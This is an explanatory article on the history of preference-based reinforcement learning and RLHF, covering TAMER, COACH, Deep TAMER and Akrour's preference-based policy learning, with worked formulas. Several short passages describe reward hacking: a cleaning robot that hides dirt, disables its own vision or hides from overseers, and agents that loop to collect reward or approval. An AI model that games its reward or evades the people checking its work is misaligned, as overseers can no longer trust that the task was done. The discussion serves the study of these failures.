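# Preference-based reinforcement learning before and after "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017)

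## Reinforcement learning and the difficulty of writing a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of on a scoring rule that a programmer wrote beforehand. Most people who know the term know it from ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way and released in November 2022. For the method, researchers usually cite "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017 and presented as a step towards safe AI. University researchers had already worked on the same problem, either to let people without programming skills teach machines or to spare engineers from assigning numerical scores to behaviour.

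### The basic vocabulary

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. For example, the agent might control a robot arm that has to clear a table. The state at any moment includes the position of the arm and of every plate and glass. When the agent takes an action, such as closing the gripper, it moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from start to finish, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. Training changes the policy so that its trajectories collect more reward.

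The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as a list of six items, $(S, A, P, R, d_0, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of possible states and actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action; "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters. $R(s,a)$ is the reward function, $d_0$ says how likely each starting state is, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted return of a trajectory $\tau$ with $H$ steps is

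$$G(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{h} R(s_h, a_h).$$

If clearing a plate earns a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a plate the robot clears ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the policy and the world.

Almost everything in that list describes the world. The reward function $R$ specifies what the designer wants the robot to do, and the theory takes it as given. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption. They removed the reward function from the process and wrote the result as MDP\R, where the backslash means "without". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, adopted the notation for TAMER, a framework for training agents through signals of approval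 and disapproval. They removed $R$ so that the human trainer alone would determine what counted as good behaviour.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) also starts from MDP\R, but replaces the missing reward function $R$ with $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$, the probability that an expert prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. It is a probability because experts make mistakes and may answer the same question differently on another day. The algorithm never has access to $\rho$, only to a finite set of the expert's answers.

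### Why rewards are hard to write

Abbeel and Ng use motorway driving to show why one might do without a hand-written reward function. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps favours the middle lane and doesn't change lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, neither believed they could specify the weights. They report that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

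Wirth and colleagues divide the difficulty of writing a reward function into four problems. The best known is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the task. Their example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once all the dirt is gone but detects dirt only through a camera, so it gets the same reward for covering the dirt as for removing it. They credit the problem to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which an office cleaning robot might cover messes with something opaque, switch off its own vision, or hide from people who could point out new messes. Christiano co-wrote that paper a year before the preferences paper.

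A robot rewarded only for clearing a table may act for a very long time before it earns anything, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for touching a plate. This is called reward shaping. The reward then has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these purposes can conflict. In a case from 1998, a simulated cyclist meant to ride to a goal learned to ride in a loop instead, because it collected the guiding reward again on each lap. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs of this sort to guiding rewards of the wrong form. In the safe form, the guiding reward is only the change in a "potential" assigned to each state, so a round trip earns nothing. This protects the goal, but the designer still has to find a useful potential.

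The designer of a reward function has to choose a finite penalty even for outcomes that seem to deserve an infinite one. Wirth and colleagues mention cancer treatment, where the patient's death must be avoided no matter what. But if death scores minus infinity, every treatment with any risk of death has an expected return of minus infinity, and the algorithm cannot rank a careful policy above a reckless one. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues quote a medical study that had settled on −60, a number nobody had argued was right. With that penalty, a one per cent risk of death lowers the expected return by 0.6 points, which a good result on some other measure can offset.

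The remaining problem is the trade-off between objectives, as in the driving example. A designer who has several numeric measures but no agreed way to weigh them usually tries different sets of weights, trains a policy on each and sees which one behaves as hoped. People can often rank outcomes without being able to say how much better one is than another. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, point out that in football a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, though it is hard to say by how much. Similarly, chess annotators have for decades marked moves as good, dubious or a blunder, and positions as better for White, without claiming how many games White would win from there.

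Preferences resolve some of these four complaints better than others. The person no longer has to choose the arbitrary −60 or fixed weights, although a method that converts the answers into a numeric score reintroduces finite numbers. Reward hacking is harder to rule out. A person who judges the vacuum cleaner from its own camera pictures will also approve when dirt is merely hidden, and Kaufmann and colleagues list the exploitation of errors in human judgment among the disputed weaknesses of RLHF.

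### What a person can give instead

Even if nobody writes a reward for the table-clearing robot, a person can still teach it in several ways. These differ mostly in what the person must be able to do.

One option is to demonstrate the task. A person steers the arm by remote control, or guides it by hand, and clears the table while the robot records. The person must be able to do the task with the robot's body. Knox and Stone note that many robots have more moving parts than a simple controller can handle, and that some tasks, such as flying a simulated helicopter, require an expert. The simplest way to use the recording is to have the robot repeat the same movements, but this fails when the plates are in different places.

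Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem by trying to infer, from recorded behaviour, the reward function which that behaviour maximises. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), but it has too many solutions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case, in which a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration.

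Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by not requiring the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with the weights $w$ unknown. The expected return of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert's return exceeds that of every policy found so far by the widest margin. It trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is tiny. Some mixture of the collected policies then has nearly the same feature totals as the expert, so it earns nearly the same return under the expert's real weights, whatever they are. Wirth and colleagues object that the method can't do better than the expert, because the person supplies every trajectory and never reacts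 to anything new that the robot tries.

Advice is a rule for a situation, such as "if a glass is still full, keep it upright." One sentence of advice can carry a lot of information, but the person giving it has to know what went wrong and why. In many of the systems that Knox and Stone reviewed, the person also had to write the rule in a scripting or programming language. Wirth and colleagues point out that in most of the advice literature, a numeric reward still defines the task and the advice only speeds up learning.

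Evaluative feedback requires less of the person, who watches the robot and presses one button when a plate lands safely in the tray and another when a fork falls on the floor. The person doesn't need to know how to operate the arm or explain each judgment, but does have to be present, attentive and quick. Knox and Stone found that when an agent makes several decisions per second, nobody can label each one. They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same button press means something different later in training.

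With preferences, a person looks at two attempts and says which was better. The person doesn't have to keep a rating scale consistent, and Cheng and colleagues stress that an answer is useful even if both attempts were poor. How much the person must know depends on what is being compared. To judge whether the robot should pick up the glass or the plate next, the person needs to foresee how the rest of the job would go after each choice. Comparing two half-cleared tables takes somewhat less foresight, and comparing two complete recordings takes hardly any, because the person can see the outcome. Wirth and colleagues consider comparisons of whole trajectories the least demanding for the expert and also the most common in the literature. However, these comparisons leave more for the algorithm to work out. If one recording ends with a broken glass and the person prefers the other, the algorithm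 still has to determine whether the grip or the speed was to blame, which is the problem of credit assignment.

### PbRL and RLHF

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is the academic name for learning a policy from comparisons instead of numeric rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues date it to 2011, when Cheng and colleagues in Germany and Riad Akrour and colleagues introduced it independently. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the newer name, RLHF, to papers on language models in 2021 and 2022, and say it initially meant the same thing as PbRL.

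The meanings of PbRL and RLHF have since diverged, though they still overlap. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the wider term, covering any method in which human feedback defines the agent's objective, whether that feedback is comparisons, rankings, approval buttons, corrections or remarks in plain language. In everyday use, RLHF tends to mean fitting a reward model, a learned function that predicts human judgments, and then training a large neural network to score well on it. PbRL, the older term, tends to mean smaller systems, often without a reward model, but Wirth and colleagues count reward learning as part of PbRL, and Christiano's group used the term for its own work in 2017. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one component of "post-training", the work done on a language model after it has learned to predict text.

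The phrase "reinforcement learning with human feedback" was in use by 2011, when Knox, Setapen and Stone published *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*. They used human approval to help a simulated car learn to climb out of a valley, but still measured success by the numeric reward. They argued that this reward is "flawless by definition", though sparse and delayed, whereas human approval is informative but fallible. Because the approval only aided learning, the work isn't RLHF under Kaufmann and colleagues' definition.

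The main dates are these:

- 2009: Knox and Stone publish TAMER.
- 2011: Akrour's group and Cheng and colleagues separately introduce learning from preferences.
- 2012: Fürnkranz and colleagues give PbRL a formal framework.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues publish "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences"; the survey by Wirth and colleagues appears in December.
- 2018: Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind propose reward modelling as a research programme for aligning AI agents.
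- 2019: OpenAI researchers apply the method to text in "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences".
- 2022: OpenAI publishes InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and then ChatGPT.

All the work listed from before 2017 was done at universities, and most of the later work was done at companies. People in the field often credit RLHF to AI safety research. How much of that credit is deserved depends on how much of the 2017 method came from earlier work, and on whether the focus on safety changed the method's design.

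## Learning from signals of approval: TAMER

Several groups had trained agents with human approval before Knox and Stone published TAMER. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) trained AIBO, Sony's robot dog, with the clicker method used by professional animal trainers. In this method, the animal first learns to associate a click with a reward and then works for the click alone. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, described a program that joined conversations in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Between May and October 2000, 254 users rewarded or punished it 3,171 times for actions such as changing the topic. In 2006 Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to train an agent in a virtual kitchen.

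Cobot and the kitchen agent used the human signal directly as reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm tried to maximize. Unlike them, TAMER had a separate model of what the person would approve of, and Knox and Stone considered this one of the features that set it apart from earlier work. This model also makes TAMER similar to RLHF, which uses a learned reward model.

### What TAMER was for

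TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone introduced it in *TAMER* (2008), where they were mainly concerned with the damage and losses an agent can cause while learning from scratch. An agent that learns by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of attempts, which wear out the parts of a physical robot and lose money in a setting such as financial investment. In 2009 their example was a self-driving car, which should not learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) listed property damage, financial loss and human injury as possible harms. A person who already understands the task could spare the agent many of these bad attempts.

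They also wanted people who cannot program to be able to teach agents. They discussed the difficulty of writing a reward function more briefly. In 2008 they mentioned tasks with several goals, such as driving, and agents whose correct behaviour depends on the preferences of the person they serve.

So Knox and Stone were motivated partly by safety, in the sense of preventing the damage an unskilled agent does while learning. They did not discuss capable agents that cause harm by pursuing a badly specified goal.

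### Predicting approval

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. Repeated presses make the signal stronger. Knox and Stone assume that a function $H(s,a)$ describes how strongly the trainer would approve of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns an estimate of this function, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, from the key presses. In their experiments the estimate was a weighted sum, $\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$, where $f$ is a list of features of the state and action and $w$ is the vector of learned weights.

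When actions are slow enough for the trainer to judge each one, the agent repeats three operations:

1. It adds up the key presses since the last time step, which gives a number $h$.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it subtracts its own prediction for the action from $h$ and uses the error to correct the weights.
3. It observes the new state, calculates $\hat{H}$ for every available action and takes the action with the highest value.

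The correction is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \,\big(h - \hat{H}(s,a)\big)\, f(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. For example, suppose a Tetris agent starts with all its weights at zero and places a piece so that it leaves one new hole in the stack. The trainer presses the disapproval key once, so $h$ is −1 and the error is also −1. With a step size of 0.01, the weight for "holes added" falls from 0 to −0.01. From then on the agent rates every placement that leaves a hole slightly lower, including placements the trainer has never seen. The weights of other features that changed, such as the height of a column, move as well, and later signals have to sort out which feature mattered.

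If $h$ is zero, the weights don't change, because the trainer may be distracted or may be satisfied with the result and have stopped training. The agent can then continue alone, using its current model.

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually include some random actions to keep the agent from getting stuck with its first habits. Knox and Stone found that their agents didn't need them and could always take the action with the highest predicted approval. When the trainer disapproves of an action often enough, its predicted approval drops below that of some alternative, and the agent tries the alternative. This works only if the trainer knows what the good alternatives are.

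TAMER also ignores future approval. It sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, so every term in the return after the first vanishes. An ordinary agent could not learn much this way. In draughts, for example, the reward is typically zero until the end of the game, and the agent has to work out which of its moves led to the result. But a person watching the game can disapprove of a bad move immediately, before it loses a piece. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, therefore treated the signal as a label for the long-term value of what the agent had just done. If the trainer of a table-clearing robot disapproves when the arm sets a glass down near the edge, the signal already reflects the likely fall.

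This reduces the problem to supervised learning, fitting a function to labelled examples. On a website accompanying the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explained how to convert Sarsa into TAMER. Sarsa is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the return from each action. To convert it, the programmer sets the discount factor to 0, makes the agent always take the top-rated action, replaces the reward with the trainer's signal and skips the update when the signal is zero.

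An agent that adds up future approval can learn to exploit the trainer. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) simulated a trainer who gave +1 for each correct step across a grid and +5 for reaching the goal. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, did badly with a discount factor of 0.99 because it kept collecting approval instead of ending the trial, like the simulated cyclist that rode in loops. TAMER learned the route from the same feedback.

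### Matching a signal to an action

Tetris agents place less than one piece per second, so a trainer can judge each placement. In Mountain Car, where the car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, which is too fast for a trainer to judge each action.

Knox and Stone assumed that each signal refers to one action and divided the credit among recent actions according to the probability that each was the one the trainer meant. This depends on how long people take to react. For Mountain Car they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. The credit for a time step is then the share of this 0.4-second window that the step covers:

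| When the step took place | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the signal | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

The agent mixes the features of these steps in the same proportions, predicts a signal for the mixture and corrects the weights as before. The latest action gets no credit, since nobody could have reacted to it yet. An even spread only roughly describes human reaction times. Knox, Fasel and Stone had proposed a curve with a peak and a long tail, which fits laboratory measurements of how fast people press a button after a visual search.

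Both versions assign credit only to past actions, but people also use praise and blame to influence what comes next. A dog owner who sees the dog staring at a cupcake shouts "No!" because of what the dog is about to do. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen, 15 of 18 people gave positive signals about empty bowls or trays that the agent had not yet touched. Knox and colleagues expected an agent that understood such signals to learn better, but saw no obvious way to divide credit between past and future actions. In the Mountain Car experiment, trainers from the AI field received written instructions not to give feedback on anything that had not happened yet. These trainers were therefore adapting to the algorithm, so their results do not show how well TAMER learns from someone who trains it as they would a dog.

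### The Tetris and Mountain Car experiments

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five were well versed in AI and four had no background in computer science. On average the agents cleared 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
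|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method are forms of policy search, which tries many versions of a policy and keeps what scores well. They eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER but learned nothing in the first few hundred games. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method limited TAMER's scores more than the trainers did. Other programs had reached far higher scores with much the same features, but they did not learn through small corrections of a fixed size.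 A weighted sum that is good enough to pick a move may also be too simple to predict a person's approval.

For Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three TAMER agents for 20 episodes, where an episode is one trip to the goal. The first agent was for practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with two Sarsa agents, one tuned to earn the most reward over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents were consistently faster than the Sarsa agent tuned for 3 episodes. They were also faster than the one tuned for 20 during the first five episodes, after which the two were about level. Agents with the five best trainers beat both Sarsa agents throughout, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes.

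The four Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better. This supports the claim that lay users can use TAMER, though four people is a very small group. In the Tetris study, Knox and Stone declined to compare the groups because that would have required far more data.

The reduction in bad attempts is harder to judge, because the comparison leaves out the fifty or more rounds of tests used to tune each Sarsa agent. It also leaves out the trainers' practice. For Mountain Car, trainers were told to drive the car themselves until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like. On a real car or robot, all of these attempts would have mattered too.

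The experiments also had an official score, either lines cleared or time to the goal. The agents never received it, but the trainers knew it and were told to maximise it. The experiments therefore show that people can convey a goal that is already written down, but are weaker evidence that people can define a goal that nobody knows how to write down.

### Whether people judge the action or the improvement

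TAMER depends on the assumption that a signal is a full judgment of an action. If so, the same action in the same state should get the same signal whatever the agent did before. But Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards. As Knox, Fasel and Stone pointed out, nobody keeps praising a student in the last year of school for knowing long division. To follow the trainer's changing standards, they used learning methods that give more weight to recent signals.

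Cobot had already shown signs of this. Its average reward fell over the five months, even though it learned the preferences of the users who had clear ones. Isbell and colleagues attributed the decline to users getting bored and to satisfied users tending to stop responding. But a decline in feedback could also mean that trainers are tired, so MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the explanations.

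They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal on a grid as fast as possible without crossing certain green cells. After each step the participant moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (reward). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked through the green cells, another saw an "alright" dog that avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a third saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round every dog took the long route. The average response to its first step was +9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one. Individual responses varied widely, but the difference between the first group and each of the others was statistically significant. Whether people rewarded or punished the same step depended on what the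 dog had done before.

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$. The advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −1. The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, which would explain why trainers gradually give less praise even when they aren't tired.

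Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the signal in this sense. In actor-critic methods, the actor holds the policy and the critic estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person. Approval makes an action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely and silence changes nothing. COACH does not build a model of the trainer. If the signals match the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which small changes cannot improve.

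In simulations, each algorithm did well on the feedback it was designed for. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the simulated trainer judged actions by a fixed standard. When the trainer's signals equalled the advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve within 100 episodes in 29 per cent of runs.

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, which took an action every 0.033 seconds based on camera images. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, but it tended to forget earlier lessons and failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used techniques suited to COACH, so the study provides little evidence of how the methods would work with ordinary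 users.

The robot study revealed a flaw in TAMER, which treats praise that is weaker than expected as criticism. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick presses of the reward button, and then to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. If the earlier presses had raised the predicted approval for staying to 5, for instance, a signal of 1 would produce an error of −4 and lower the prediction. Knox and Stone had recommended following the trainer's changing standards, but this doesn't prevent the mistake and may make it worse. The mistake arises because the strength of the signal matters, which it doesn't when people only choose the better of two behaviours.

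How an agent should interpret approval remained an open question after COACH. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH too can behave sub-optimally, even when the feedback equals the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges whether trainers' signals reflect the advantage, a reward or a target policy.

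### Combining approval with reward

TAMER agents learned quickly but often levelled off below agents that learned from reward. In their 2010 paper, Knox and Stone tried to get the benefits of both. They took two models of approval from the Mountain Car experiment, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the 19, and tested eight ways of using them to help a Sarsa agent over 500 episodes.

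The most effective method left the agent's estimates of return, $Q(s,a)$, alone and used approval only to influence its choices. The agent took the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \beta \hat{H}(s,a),$$

and after each episode the weight $\beta$ shrank by 2 per cent. After 100 episodes about 13 per cent of the original influence remained, so the trainer guided the early attempts and the reward determined the final behaviour. With either model of approval, the agent ended up performing better than Sarsa alone or TAMER alone. Most of the methods that beat Sarsa at the end of 500 episodes also beat a Sarsa agent that had trained for 1,000.

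One of the failed methods turned predicted approval into a potential for each state, the safe form of guiding reward that Ng and his co-authors had described in 1999. It had less effect than any other method. Knox and Stone concluded that the signals probably carry information about which action is best in a given state, but hardly any about which states are good to be in. They added that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about states. Either way, a model of approval isn't simply a reward function that an agent can maximise over the long run, whereas RLHF usually trains its reward model for that use.

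### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER relied on features chosen by a programmer, such as the number of holes in a Tetris stack. In September 2017, after the preferences paper by Christiano and colleagues had come out, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network. Stone wrote the paper with researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory. They tested the method on the Atari game Bowling, where the agent had to learn from images of the screen. Each state consisted of the two latest images, or 51,200 numbers.

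A network of this size would normally need far more feedback than one person can give, so Warnell and colleagues split it in two. They first trained one part, without human feedback, to compress the images into 100 numbers from which a separate network could reconstruct them. The images came from a simulated player making random moves. They then froze this part and used the trainer's signals to train only the other part, a small network that converts the 100 numbers into a predicted approval for each of the four actions.

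They also reused the feedback. The agent stored every signal with the actions it might refer to and used this store for an update every 10 time steps, whereas people sent a signal only about once every 25. The window for credit assignment ran from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the signal, so at about 20 frames per second, each key press applied to some 76 frames. As in the original TAMER, the agent always took the action with the highest predicted approval.

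Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional games tester by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did, which fits Knox and Stone's argument that a person can judge a performance without being able to match it. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed in 15 minutes, and in earlier work they had not mastered the game even after 50 to 100 million training steps.

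Bowling was the only test, and it was a favourable one. The game gives little reward to learn from, which makes it difficult for ordinary reinforcement learning. But the player makes only a few decisions per ball (where to stand, when to release it and whether to make it spin), and a spectator can easily judge each one.

Warnell and colleagues compared Deep TAMER with the method of Christiano and colleagues, which also combined deep learning with human judgments. Christiano's agent needed a simulator running in the background and about 10 million time steps, while Deep TAMER learned in real time from a few thousand steps on ordinary hardware, such as a laptop. Deep TAMER also needed a simulator, but only beforehand, to collect the images. Its speed depended too on a person who watched the agent continuously and sent around a thousand signals in 15 minutes. With Christiano's method, a person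 only compared pairs of short clips that the agent selected, so nobody had to watch most of its 10 million steps.

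## Learning from rankings of whole behaviours

A TAMER trainer has to watch the agent all the time and react to individual actions. In the method Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) described in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, a person only has to watch a robot complete a whole run and then say whether it was better or worse than earlier runs.

They designed the method for swarm robotics, in which many small and possibly unreliable robots work together. An engineer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing how each robot should behave to achieve it, and so cannot write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate its behaviour. A person can hardly take the place of a swarm robot to give a demonstration anyway. Simulators are of limited use because the computation they need grows faster than the size of the swarm, and small variations in manufacturing make real robots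 differ from one another.

A person who watches two behaviours can often say which is closer to the goal. Akrour and his co-authors wanted to train a robot with a few dozen to a couple of hundred such judgments.

### The four steps

Preference-based policy learning, or PPL, repeats four steps:

1. **Demonstrate.** The robot follows one policy for a fixed number of time steps and records its sensor readings and motor commands.
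2. **Rank.** The expert places this run in a ranking of all the runs shown so far.
3. **Learn a score.** A program fits a function that gives higher scores to the behaviours the expert ranked higher.
4. **Self-train.** The robot tries out new policies without the expert, scores them with the learned function and selects one to demonstrate next.

PbRL researchers call the learned score a utility function. It replaces the expert during self-training, so the expert never sees most of the robot's attempts. The reward model in RLHF has the same purpose, although PPL scores a run only as a whole.

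The method needs two runs to start with, and randomly chosen policies usually do nothing interesting enough to rank. The robot therefore tries a batch of policies and demonstrates the one with the most varied sensor readings, then the one that differs most from it.

### Describing a behaviour

The robot's policy is a small neural network whose weights completely determine how the robot reacts. The weights are still a poor basis for a score, because a tiny change in them can alter the behaviour drastically. For example, a slightly stronger tendency to turn left at obstacles may take the robot to another part of the building.

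PPL instead describes a policy by what the robot sensed and did. At each time step, the robot compares its current sensor and motor values with a stored list of earlier ones. If they differ from every entry by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$ on at least one sensor or motor, they become a new entry. Each entry is the centre of a cluster of similar readings, and PPL describes a run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. For example, if the only two clusters were "close to a wall" and "in the open", a robot that spent 80 per cent of its time close to a wall would have the description (0.8, 0.2).

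Nobody has to choose which features matter for the task, whereas the apprenticeship learning of Abbeel and Ng relied on features chosen by a programmer. The description discards the order of events, so a robot that crosses the room and then stops at the wall may get the same numbers as one that waits at the wall first. The number of clusters also grows exponentially as the threshold becomes finer.

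### The ranking support vector machine

Akrour and colleagues turned rankings into a score using the ranking support vector machine, which Joachims developed in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) to improve search results. Suppose someone clicks on the first, third and seventh links on a page of results. The clicks suggest that the user found the third link more promising than the second, and the seventh more promising than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. They don't show that the clicked pages are relevant in absolute terms, since a better page may be further down, where the user never looked. Joachims therefore needed a method that could learn from comparisons alone.

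In PPL the score of a behaviour $u$ is a weighted sum, $J(u) = w \cdot u$, with one weight for each cluster. Whenever the expert ranks behaviour $i$ above behaviour $j$, the score of $i$ should be higher by at least 1. The program looks for the weights that

$$\text{minimise}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij}
\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot u_i - w\cdot u_j \ge 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0.$$

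The slack $\xi_{ij}$ is the amount by which a pair falls short of the required gap, and $C$ sets how heavily that shortfall is penalised. With "hard margins", the program allows no slack, so a single contradictory judgment could make the problem impossible to solve. Keeping the weights small prevents the program from creating the gap of 1 just by scaling up every weight, so it has to find a direction that separates the ranked behaviours well.

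For example, suppose an expert ranks three of a robot's behaviours, (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), from worst to best. Each step up the ranking moves 0.3 of the robot's time from the first cluster to the second. With hard margins, the smallest weights that put a gap of 1 between neighbouring behaviours are (−1.67, 1.67), which give the three behaviours scores of −1, 0 and 1.

The robot can now score a run that the expert has not seen. A run of (0.4, 0.6) scores 0.33, which places it between the second and third behaviours. A run of (0.1, 0.9) scores

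$$-1.67 \times 0.1 + 1.67 \times 0.9 \approx 1.33,$$

so the robot expects the expert to like it better than anything so far. The highest possible score with two clusters is 1.67, for a robot that never leaves the second one. The expert's ranking contains no evidence about such extreme behaviour, and the score is simply extending a trend. PPL checks the extrapolation by demonstrating the new policy and asking the expert again.

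The weights can also fall as training goes on. Early in training, being halfway to the goal distinguishes the better runs, so it gets a high weight. Once the robot regularly reaches the goal, time spent halfway becomes a sign of a worse run. The weights therefore describe what separates good from bad behaviours seen so far, and may not be a lasting description of what the expert wants.

### The exploration term

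Clusters that the robot discovers during self-training have a weight of zero, because they played no part in any ranked run. A robot that only maximised its score would have no reason to visit them. PPL therefore selects the policy with the highest value of

$$F(u) = J(u) + \alpha E(u),$$

where $E(u)$ measures how different the behaviour is from the most similar one that the expert has already ranked. To compare two behaviours, PPL counts the clusters that only the first visited ($a$), only the second visited ($b$) and both visited ($c$). Their difference is

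$$\Delta = \frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{a+c}\,\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Suppose the robot in the example finds a third cluster and has to choose between (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The first candidate scores 1.33, but it visits the same two clusters as every earlier run, so its exploration term is −1. The second scores 0.5, but its exploration term is about −0.41. The robot demonstrates the first candidate if $\alpha = 1$ and the second if $\alpha = 2$. PPL raises $\alpha$ after a demonstration that improves on the earlier ones and lowers it a little after each failure.

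Akrour and colleagues' convergence proof covers only an artificial problem, a row of $N$ positions where a policy is better the further right it gets. In each round, the probability of generating the policy that goes exactly one step further is at least $1/(eN)$, or about 3.7 per cent for ten positions.

### The experiments of 2011

In these experiments, a program ranked the runs in place of a human expert. It compared them by a fixed criterion and gave the result to the algorithm as the expert's preference. The experiments also took place in a simulator, although the purpose of the method was to do without one. The stated reason was reproducibility. All results are averages over 41 runs.

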